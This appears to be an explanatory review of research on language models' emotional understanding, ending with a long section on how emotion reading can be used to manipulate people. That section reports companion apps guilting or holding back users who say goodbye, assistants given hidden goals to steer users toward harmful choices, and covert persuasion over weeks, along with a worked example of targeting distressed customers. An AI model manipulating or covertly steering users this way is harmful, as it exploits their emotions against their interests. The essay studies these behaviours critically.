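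The table shows the average scores. The original human samples come from the studies that introduced the tests. The later samples are British and American adults whom Schlegel and colleagues tested in the second part of their research, using shortened versions of the STEM and STEU.

| Test | Random guessing | Original human sample | Later human sample | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 25% | 52% | 69% | 78% |
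| STEU | 20% | 60% | 63% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20% | 67% | 68% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 56% | 54% | 86% |
| GECo Management | 20% | 45% | 54% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% across the five tests, while the original samples averaged 56%. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. The later samples averaged 62%, which would reduce the models' lead from 25 points to 19, though the shortened tests make this comparison rough.

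People's scores on GECo Regulation are barely better than guessing. Someone who picks two of the four thoughts at random gets an average of half a point per item, because most random pairs contain one helpful thought and one unhelpful one. Adults probably know more about coping than this suggests. Test-takers choose the thoughts they *would* have, so someone who knows that brooding doesn't help may honestly answer that they would brood. A model has no such habits to report, so its answer depends only on which thoughts it treats as correct. Schlegel and colleagues note that what people can do in emotional tasks often differs from what they usually do.

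Items that people found hard were often hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 105 items in the analysis. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the clues in the text in a similar way. But how hard an item was for people accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' success from item to item.

### Test items written by a model

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. The researchers first told it the correct answers to the items it had got wrong, then asked for new scenarios with response options and an answer key. They revised their instructions until the items had the right form, for example with options that contained the required coping strategies.

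A model could do this by rewording the originals. As a check, 434 people rated the similarity of 3,174 pairs of old and new scenarios on a seven-point scale. Of the 105 new scenarios, 13 scored 5 or more against at least one original, and even these usually differed in the details or in the emotion involved. One new scenario, which raters matched with an abstract description of reaching a goal, nearly gives away its answer with the statement that a man "felt a wave of contentment" as he looked at his artwork.

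Another 467 people then took an original test and its new counterpart without knowing that a model had written one of them. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new tests, and the researchers judged the two sets statistically equivalent in difficulty. But scores on some individual tests differed widely. People scored 93% on the new STEM compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends compared with 68% on the original.

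The new tests were also slightly worse at measuring what the old ones measure. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with another test of emotional intelligence, compared with 0.32 for the originals, although the study was too small to be sure of this difference. The new STEU's internal consistency, which approaches 1 when all the items measure the same thing, was only 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the original. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can supply a first pool of items but that test makers still need to test them on people.

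### Memorised answers, scoring keys and comparison groups

The items of the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. Researchers call this contamination. If it happened, the tests would measure memory rather than emotional understanding.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result. The models got more than a fifth of the STEM and STEU items wrong, which would be surprising if they had memorised the answer key. They also beat the original human sample by 30 points on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, compared with 18 to 26 points on the three tests that are online. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people score lower on GECo Regulation when they answer honestly about their habits. ChatGPT-4 also wrote usable new items, which is further evidence against pure memorisation, though it may have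 learned the general pattern from published items.

The models may also have learned the theories behind the answer keys. Many textbooks cover appraisal theory and conflict-management theory, but the Australian undergraduates who took the STEU may never have read them. Part of the models' lead may therefore reflect familiarity with how psychologists classify situations. This knowledge is legitimate and can be useful, but its value depends on how good the classification is.

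Consensus scoring creates a different problem, because a program can outscore the average person without knowing anything the group doesn't. If 60% of people choose the most popular answer on every item, the average person scores 60%, while a program that always gives that answer scores 100%. Language models learn from the writing of a huge number of people, so they are well placed to give the majority's answer. If most people would feel hurt in a situation, "hurt" is the best guess about a stranger in it. But a perfect score then shows only that the model makes the best guess, which is still wrong about everyone who feels something else.

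Answer keys written by experts can also be debatable. In one item from a newer test, a best man has seen the groom misbehave at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom. The experts think he should advise her to postpone the wedding if serious doubts remain. Many sensible people would instead suggest that she talk to the groom, which is one of the answers the experts reject.

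The comparison groups are another weakness. The original samples were made up of undergraduates, university staff and online workers, not counsellors, mediators or others who deal with emotions for a living. The later samples were older, averaging in their late thirties, and did better overall, but they were also members of the general public, paid about £9 an hour to take the tests. A comparison group of such professionals might narrow the gap, but these data don't show by how much.

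### What "superhuman" could mean

The scores above show that the models beat the average person. That is not enough to call them superhuman, a term that fits chess programs because they beat the best players in the world. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the original GEMOK-Blends sample did at least as well as the average model, compared with about 8% for the STEU and 5% for GECo Management. On the other two tests the figure is under 1%, but the GECo Regulation result has the problem already described, and the later sample did much better on the shortened STEM.

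The word also covers several different abilities. A model might know what people typically feel in a described situation but misread a particular stranger. It might read one message well but lose track of how the person feels over a long conversation, or recognise distress but respond badly. Each ability needs separate evidence and a separate comparison with people.

### Typical feelings and hidden ones

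The evidence is strongest for predicting typical feelings. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* describes a study, separate from the five tests, in which 519 people rated how videos and images made them feel on 48 scales. GPT-4 predicted their reactions to 354 videos and 300 images with high accuracy. The answers in this study came from real people instead of a theory. Predicting typical feelings may be enough for an advertiser, because an advertisement only has to work on the average viewer.

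Such scores can depend heavily on the test, as an earlier result shows. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, in which people write about how they and another character would feel. Both models scored 97, while French men average 56 and French women 59. But answers score higher on this scale when they describe feelings in a complex and varied way, which is easy for a program that writes fluently.

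ChatGPT-4 did less well in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* It correctly answered all 13 questions about stories involving, for example, persuasion and double bluffs, but only 38 of 58 questions about characters' emotions. It had particular trouble with sadness and anger.

EmoBench, a benchmark from 2024, also produced less favourable results. It uses scenarios written for the benchmark, some of which involve identifying mixed emotions and their causes, while others involve choosing the best response to a dilemma. Herbert and colleagues describe the gap between people and models on it as substantial. The models of that time are long out of date, so EmoBench is now useful mainly for showing that the choice of scenarios can reverse the ranking of people and machines.

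*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that covers more than multiple-choice questions about obvious emotions. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 480 items in both English and Chinese. Language models drafted many of the items, and psychologists and psychotherapists selected and revised them. The table gives the nine models' lowest and highest scores on the 300 items with a fixed answer.

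| Task | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an openly expressed emotion | 43–60% | 49–67% |
| Recognising a hidden emotion | 23–38% | 36–58% |
| Predicting an emotion from a situation | 32–55% | 41–57% |
| Choosing the best thing to say or do | 57–69% | 59–70% |
| Rating the severity of a suicidal crisis | 42–72% | 34–77% |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones, in both languages. In one hidden-emotion item, a woman who has caught her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend asks whether she should leave the two of them to it. Her offer sounds considerate, but the model has to recognize that she is angry. In another, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models misclassified this restrained pushback as hurt feelings.

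These low percentages are better than they look. The models had to choose from 62 emotions, so guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, and some items required more than one label. The list includes annoyance, irritability, resentment and dissatisfaction, and a model that chose the wrong one got no credit. The items were also designed around indirect ways of speaking common in Chinese, which may be one reason the English scores are lower.

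Lv and colleagues' results show that a model's high score on openly expressed emotion is a poor guide to how it will handle someone who is angry but polite. They compared the models only with one another, so their results don't show whether models are worse than people at recognising hidden emotion.

The crisis items had five levels, from passive thoughts of suicide to an imminent attempt. Most models tended to overestimate the risk. Several gave a raised risk level to a user who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. A false alarm does less harm here than a missed case, but a service with few human counsellors has to decide whom to call first, and exaggerated ratings make that harder.

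### Reading a particular stranger

Researchers need a person's own account to test whether someone else can read that person's emotions. In an empathic-accuracy task, a volunteer describes a real emotional event on video and reports how they felt. Other people watch the video or read a transcript and estimate the volunteer's feelings. Researchers score these estimates by how closely they match the volunteer's report, not a theorist's view of what the volunteer should have felt.

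In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos of people speaking, and compared the models with 127 students. Some students read the same transcripts, while others watched the videos and could also use the speakers' faces and voices. The models did as well as the students or better, for both positive and negative emotions.

This result is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice test provides, because the speakers themselves supplied the correct answers. It also suggests that people make poor use of what a speaker says, since the models needed only the words. But the speakers had agreed to tell an emotional story from their own lives, so their words probably revealed more about their feelings than an ordinary message does. The people compared with the models were students, and a therapist or an old friend of the speaker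 might have done better.

In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, the models did better than other readers at labeling the writer's emotions, but most of their labels still did not match the writer's. An employer or insurer who wants to act on a reading of one individual needs to know how often such readings are right, not just that a model does better than a stranger.

### Following one person through a conversation

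A person's mood can change as they talk, partly because of the replies they get. For *AttuneBench* (2026), Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues recorded 200 real conversations between 11 American adults and language models on topics such as money, politics and friends. Participants could mark any turn where their mood shifted, choosing from 20 emotion words. They also noted what the model had done at each turn and what they would have liked it to do.

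Another 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict what the participants had marked in each turn of the conversations. Ten scored an F1 of 0.13 to 0.14 on the emotion words, and the other scored 0.11. With partial credit for near misses, the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.28. These are the newest models tested in this section, but developers have since released stronger ones.

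Part of the difficulty is that marking a mood shift was optional, so a model had to predict both the feeling and whether the person would report it. The 20 words also come from a standard psychological questionnaire that has no word for sadness. Lubrano and colleagues had three people repeat some of the tasks on seven of the conversations, but did not report results for the emotion words. It is therefore unclear whether a human reader would do better than 0.14.

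People and models scored similarly on other tasks. The three people were right 74% to 81% of the time about how participants wanted the model to behave, and the 11 models averaged 77% to 83% over all the conversations. The people correctly predicted which of two replies a participant preferred 50% to 72% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65% of the time over all the conversations, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people and seven conversations are too few for a firm comparison, but the results don't suggest that models are far ahead.

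As the conversations went on, models got somewhat worse at describing what had happened. Their accuracy on questions about the other model's behaviour fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. Their predictions of emotion did not decline in the same way and were best in the middle third. The conversations were short, with six turns as the researchers' dividing line between shorter and longer ones, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform with someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year.

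The models were much worse at predicting the emotions of participants who had a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, predictions scored 0.20 for this group and 0.31 for the other participants, and all 11 models showed this gap. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so one or two unusual people could account for much of the gap. If larger studies find the same gap, it would be a serious problem, because people with depression or anxiety are among those who might most want emotional support from a chatbot. Giving the models a participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation did not improve most models' overall scores.

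Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never answered correctly when asked what had felt wrong in conversations that participants rated poorly. They failed so consistently that the problem may be the format of their answers more than their understanding.

### Responding well

In Lv and colleagues' study, the models that were best at recognising emotions were not always the best at responding to them. The models wrote replies to people in distress, and a judge compared these in pairs. Each model then received an Elo rating based on its wins and losses, as chess players do. GPT-5 had the second-best average on the items with fixed answers in both Chinese and English, but came last of nine in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with middling test scores, came first in English conversation. The correlation between the test and conversation rankings in English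 was about −0.3, though with only nine models this could easily be chance.

One user described cooking an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication strategies and a list of options. Doubao, which ranked first in Chinese, addressed the comparison with the colleague that had hurt her.

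Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine competitors, judged these contests. The researchers hid which model had written each reply, and they had checked Gemini's verdicts against those of psychologists. When tested as a judge, GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more often overall than Gemini did, so it was better at judging replies than its own replies would suggest. The contests also penalised long answers, which puts a model that tends to give lists of advice at a disadvantage.

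Human readers generally rate models' replies highly. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies 4.14 to 4.20. The difference is moderate. A randomly chosen model reply has a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply about 61% of the time. The paper cites a pooled estimate from 19 comparisons that would put this figure at about 65%.

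Readers also often perceive chatbots as more empathic than clinicians in written exchanges, though not in dermatology, according to the meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. The paper reports that many studies used unvalidated rating scales and recommends getting feedback from patients themselves. Clinicians answering messages between appointments may also have less time to write something kind.

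In several of these studies, the raters were outsiders, and a reply they rate highly may do little for the person who asked for help. *HEART* (2026) compared people and models in the same supportive conversations and found that some models were perceived as more empathetic than the average person. These models achieved this mainly through warm and fluent wording, while people used a wider range of strategies and drew more on the context.

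In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants and found that people rated the same kind of AI-written reply as more empathic when they believed a human had written it. Blind comparisons therefore overstate how empathic a chatbot's replies will seem to users who know they are talking to a chatbot, which some laws require companies to tell them.

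People's scores in these comparisons may also be easy to improve. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model playing someone with a realistic problem. The participants reported feeling empathy but regularly failed to express it. Personal feedback from a language model made them significantly better at expressing it, without making their messages all sound alike. So some of the models' advantage in these ratings may come from putting concern into words, which people can learn to do, rather than from a better understanding of how the other person feels.

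## How emotion reading can be used to manipulate people

Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, instead of giving them reasons. For example, if an airline truthfully tells every customer that a flight is nearly full, it gives them a useful reason to book soon. If it shows the message only to customers who seem frightened, because frightened people compare fewer prices, it is manipulating them.

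An emotional message is not always manipulative. A doctor, for example, may be right to alarm a patient who ignores chest pain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

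### The sensing-and-influence loop

Emotion recognition can feed manipulation through a loop of five steps. Suppose a customer whose flight has been cancelled opens the airline's chat window.

1. The software senses a signal, such as short, misspelt messages in capital letters.
2. It infers a state, in this case distress.
3. It chooses a message, perhaps an expensive flexible ticket with a countdown clock.
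4. It records whether the customer buys, hesitates or leaves.
5. It adjusts, either by changing the next message to this customer or by changing what it shows to similar customers in future.

The last two steps can make the emotion label unnecessary. With data from enough customers, the software can learn that people who type in capitals late at night tend to accept offers with a countdown timer. It would then exploit distress even though no part of the program was built to detect it.

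Companies can also influence people through emotion without reading anyone's feelings, for example by showing every visitor a countdown clock that makes some of them anxious. A chatbot may also persuade people only because it argues well. To find out what emotion reading contributes, researchers have to keep the chatbot's goal, arguments and emotional tone the same and vary only the information it has about the person's emotional state.

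Provoking a chosen emotion can be difficult too. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) describes a test of a conversational agent with 20 users, most of whom felt calm or attentive at the start. In the first round of conversation, the agent tried to evoke surprise in seven users, disgust in five, anger in three and other emotions in the rest. Afterwards, users most often reported feeling attentive, a state the agent had not tried to evoke in anyone.

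### What reading adds to a sales message

Emotion reading can help a seller when calm and distressed customers respond best to different messages. In an invented example, 60% of customers are calm and 40% are distressed. A neutral message persuades 10% of either group. An urgent one persuades 25% of distressed customers but only 4% of calm ones, because it puts calm people off.

A seller who can't tell calm customers from distressed ones has to send everyone the same message. The neutral message persuades 10% of all customers. The urgent message persuades 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 25%, or 12.4%, so the seller does better with the urgent one. A seller who could read everyone perfectly would send the neutral message to calm customers and the urgent one to distressed customers, and would persuade 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25%, or 16%.

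Real systems make mistakes. If $a$ is the share of people the system classifies correctly, and it is equally accurate for both groups, the percentage of customers persuaded is:

$$0.6\,[10a + 4(1-a)] + 0.4\,[25a + 10(1-a)] = 6.4 + 9.6a$$

This exceeds 12.4 only when $a$ is above 0.625.

| Accuracy | Customers persuaded | Change per million customers, compared with sending everyone the urgent message |
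|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2% | −12,000 |
| 62.5% | 12.4% | 0 |
| 70% | 13.1% | +7,200 |
| 80% | 14.1% | +16,800 |
| 100% | 16.0% | +36,000 |

A system that is right 70% of the time would be unacceptable for deciding which employees are unstable, but a seller can still profit from it. Among a million customers, it misreads 300,000 but still produces 7,200 more sales.

At 60% accuracy the same system would lose sales. The earlier rough estimates for placing someone on the right side of average were 60% from facial expressions and 73% from written answers to a direct question about mood. Sorting people into calm and distressed is a slightly different task, but on these numbers a seller might do better with no system than with one that reads faces, and could gain from one that uses what customers write about how they feel.

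Reading emotions helps the seller in this example only because the urgent message puts calm people off. If it persuaded 10% of them, as the neutral message does, the seller would send it to everyone without needing to know how they felt. Many manipulative tactics may likewise not depend on reading emotions.

Emotion recognition is most dangerous to distressed people when they are a minority whom the seller would otherwise have no reason to target. If 40% of customers are distressed, the urgent message is already the best one to send to everyone, so distressed customers receive it with or without emotion recognition. All the extra sales come from calm customers, who now get a message that suits them. If only 20% are distressed, the neutral message is the better one to send to everyone, because it persuades 10% of customers and the urgent one would persuade only 8.2%. Adding a system with 70%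 accuracy then raises the share of all customers who buy only from 10% to 10.7%, but it roughly doubles the share of distressed customers who buy, from 10% to 20.5%.

When distressed customers are a very small minority, the seller needs much better information. Sending the urgent message to a distressed customer raises the chance of a sale by 15 percentage points, while sending it to a calm one by mistake lowers it by 6. Acting on flags therefore pays only if more than two in seven flagged customers are distressed. The workplace system in the earlier example would lose this seller money because only 13.6% of its flags are right, but the version with 99% specificity would bring a gain, since about 61% of its flags are right.

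A large company can test for small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12.4% and 13.1%, it would need about 34,000 customers in each of two groups, which an online retailer could get in a day. Academic experiments on emotion sensing have had a few dozen participants, so they could miss an effect that would be valuable to a company.

### Experiments that vary emotion sensing

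*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) comes closest to isolating how much sensing adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In this study of measures such as heart rate and pupil diameter, people wore sensors while talking with a persuasive chatbot. They wore the sensors in every conversation, but the chatbot received the readings in only some, and participants did not know at first that it could. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had access to the signals. Their attitudes moved at least one point towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with access (53%) and in 12 of 46 without (26%).

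That difference is large, but the study is small. If the conversations were independent of one another, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 46 percentage points. The experiment also measured immediate changes in people's ratings, which may have reversed by the next day. The results also don't show that the chatbot correctly identified anyone's emotions. It could have inferred from a rising pulse that a topic mattered to the person, which is useful to a persuader whether the person is angry or delighted.

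An earlier experiment found no persuasive effect. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) describes 42 university students talking to a small humanoid robot called NAO about sleep and caffeine before exams. For 27 of them, the software transcribed what the student said, translated it into English, inferred an emotion with the help of a word list and picked a scripted reply to match. The other 15 heard neutral versions of the replies. The adaptive robot was no better at persuading students that eight hours' sleep and moderate coffee help with exams, though students attributed more empathy and more of a mental life to it.

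With groups of 27 and 15, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, and many of the students may have agreed with the robot about sleep before they met it. The emotion detector was crude by current standards. The adapted robot also differed from the neutral one both in responding to the student's emotion and in using emotional language. A robot that expressed sympathy at random might have seemed just as empathic.

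A better-controlled experiment would give one group a chatbot that receives each user's own signals and another group a chatbot that receives signals recorded from someone else. Both chatbots would adapt and use emotional language equally often, but only the first would be responding to its user's signals.

### Provoking emotion, from news feeds to goodbyes

In 2014, Facebook published the best-known experiment on provoking emotion online. Its researchers altered the emotional content that users saw, to test whether people adopt the emotions that are over-represented in their social network. They did not need to detect each user's mood before choosing what to show them. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, object that such experiments manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people involved. They studied a random sample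 of Twitter users for a week without changing what anyone saw.

Some evidence comes from companion apps, which are in everyday use and offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% on Flourish, a wellness app, and they did so more often in longer conversations. For an app that earns money from the time people spend on it, a goodbye is a clear sign that it is about to lose a user's attention.

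In the study, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

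The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other cases, the chatbot implied that it would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so the researchers think they are default behaviour and don't depend on a long relationship with the user. The audit cannot show whether a developer wrote them deliberately, and training on user approval might produce some of them unintentionally.

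To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modelled on the audit. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

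| Answer to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Statistical tests suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tests found no effect of guilt, perhaps because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite about it. One person reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

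Hinting at something more to say kept people chatting longest and did not make readers any more inclined to quit. This makes it the most attractive tactic for a company and the hardest for users to notice. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. However, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" invites a reply, unlike a plain goodbye. The experiments never had the chatbot raise an unemotional point, such as a reminder about tomorrow's weather, so some of the extra messages may reflect ordinary manners.

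None of these apps needed to read emotions to use the tactics. The cue is a typed farewell, which a list of 60 phrases can detect, and in the experiment everyone in a group received the same reply however they felt. An app that could tell lonely users from busy ones might choose its words better. De Freitas and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a company can get a good deal of extra attention from users without detecting their emotions.

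### Assistants with a hidden goal

Several experiments have tested what happens when an assistant secretly works against its user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and one with a low starting price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

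One version of the assistant was told to help. Another had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. In emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In financial decisions, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. For the helpful assistant, the paper gives 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but either figure leaves a large gap.

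The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, including 87% of those who took financial advice from the version without the list. In the financial tasks, 29% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13% of those whose assistant did not. In emotional decisions the figures were 10% and 8%, so people were less likely to notice manipulation when the subject was their own feelings.

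Emotion reading may have contributed to these results, because both manipulative assistants had instructions to reason about the user's emotions and personality-related weaknesses. But they also had a different goal from the helpful assistant, and all three received a personality profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading people from the effect of giving them bad advice.

Bad advice alone can lead people to make worse choices. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. The share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference.

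Akbulut and colleagues examined emotional tactics more directly in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants read cards that argued for one side of a policy, investment or health choice. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and was told either to use manipulative tactics or only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had not.

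More manipulation often did not bring more influence. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an outside group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Still, they don't support the idea that frightening people reliably persuades them. A system that used fear only on the people most susceptible to it might do better, but the study did not test tactics personalised to exploit vulnerable people.

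### Persuasion by volume of information

Language models can be very persuasive without any special insight into feelings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After debaters spent about eight hours studying the model that had beaten them, it still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did.

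The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the model write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its replies shrank from 294 words to about 55, and the checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

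Limiting the model also made people feel less understood, so attunement may still have played a role, but ratings of the model's arguments fell by almost twice as much. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. They should have been more persuasive if sensitivity to the other person were the main source of influence in short policy arguments.

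Charitable giving is closer to a purchase, and emotion might matter more there. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants rated the model higher on emotional activation, but also on every other quality in the questionnaire. The model was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, and nobody varied its ability to read the donor's emotions.

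### Personalisation

Studies of personalised messages test the related idea that knowing more about someone makes it easier to change their mind, and the results are mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and found that all four changed attitudes, but messages tailored to the individual did little better than a single generic message. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment in which personalisation had only small effects, and a 2024 study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

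The earlier sales example suggests why tailoring can fail. Tailoring works only if messages affect people very differently and there is information that predicts who will respond to which message. Age, party and personality may be too weak as predictors. If one strong message works about equally well on everyone, even perfect information about each person won't improve the results.

These null results don't settle the question for emotion. A personality profile stays the same from day to day, but someone's distress may last only an hour, and an urgent message might work only during that hour. Most of this research also concerns political opinions, and people may be easier to influence through their mood when they are deciding whether to buy something or end a conversation.

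Evidence is also mixed on whether chatbots are more persuasive when they can adapt during a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. When conversation does help, it may be because the chatbot gives more information or answers a person's objections, neither of which requires reading emotion.

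### Covert persuasion in daily use

People in experiments have agreed to have a persuasive conversation, which users of ordinary chatbots rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another was unmodified, and some of its users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

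The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36, or 21 points, for the one open conversation. A covert chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up, and economic policy may not come up often in everyday use, such as asking for a recipe. The small covert effect is reassuring about hidden political arguments, but it is weaker evidence about products whose users talk about their feelings every day. The covert chatbot's task was to argue about a policy, and the experiment did not vary whether it had information about the user's mood.

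Persuasion also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The fading matters less to a seller, who only needs the customer to stay persuaded until they pay.

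Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and the results would be visible. He finds no evidence of that. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into meaningful real-world influence.

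Their argument is strongest for elections, where many people are looking for large effects. It is weaker for commerce, because the 0.7-point gain in the sales example would be worth having for a large retailer, but outsiders could not detect it without access to the retailer's own tests. De Freitas and colleagues also found manipulative messages in popular apps by saying goodbye to them, so at least some manipulation already happens outside the laboratory.

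### Benefits from the same ability

The arithmetic in the sales example also applies to someone who wants to help. Suppose the two messages are ways of persuading struggling piano students to keep practising, and that encouragement works on discouraged students but irritates confident ones. A teaching program that could tell them apart would persuade more students to continue, but it would need the same 62.5% accuracy to do better than encouraging everyone.

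There is some evidence that emotionally responsive systems help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research showing that conversations with a companion can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. A warm reply to what someone has just written may be enough to make them feel heard, so this research doesn't isolate the effect of emotion reading any better than most studies of manipulation do. The audit of Flourish shows that a companion can respond warmly without trying to keep users from leaving. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

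Help and manipulation can also occur within a few lines of each other. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a 2026 interview study of companion users, describes a man who told his AI companion that he felt a bit down. The companion encouraged him to describe his feelings, and he said her words made him feel better. She then prolonged the conversation by asking whether he now felt "a soft warmth, or just relief", and offered to keep sweet-talking him for as long as he liked.

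## What emotion reading means for human oversight of AI

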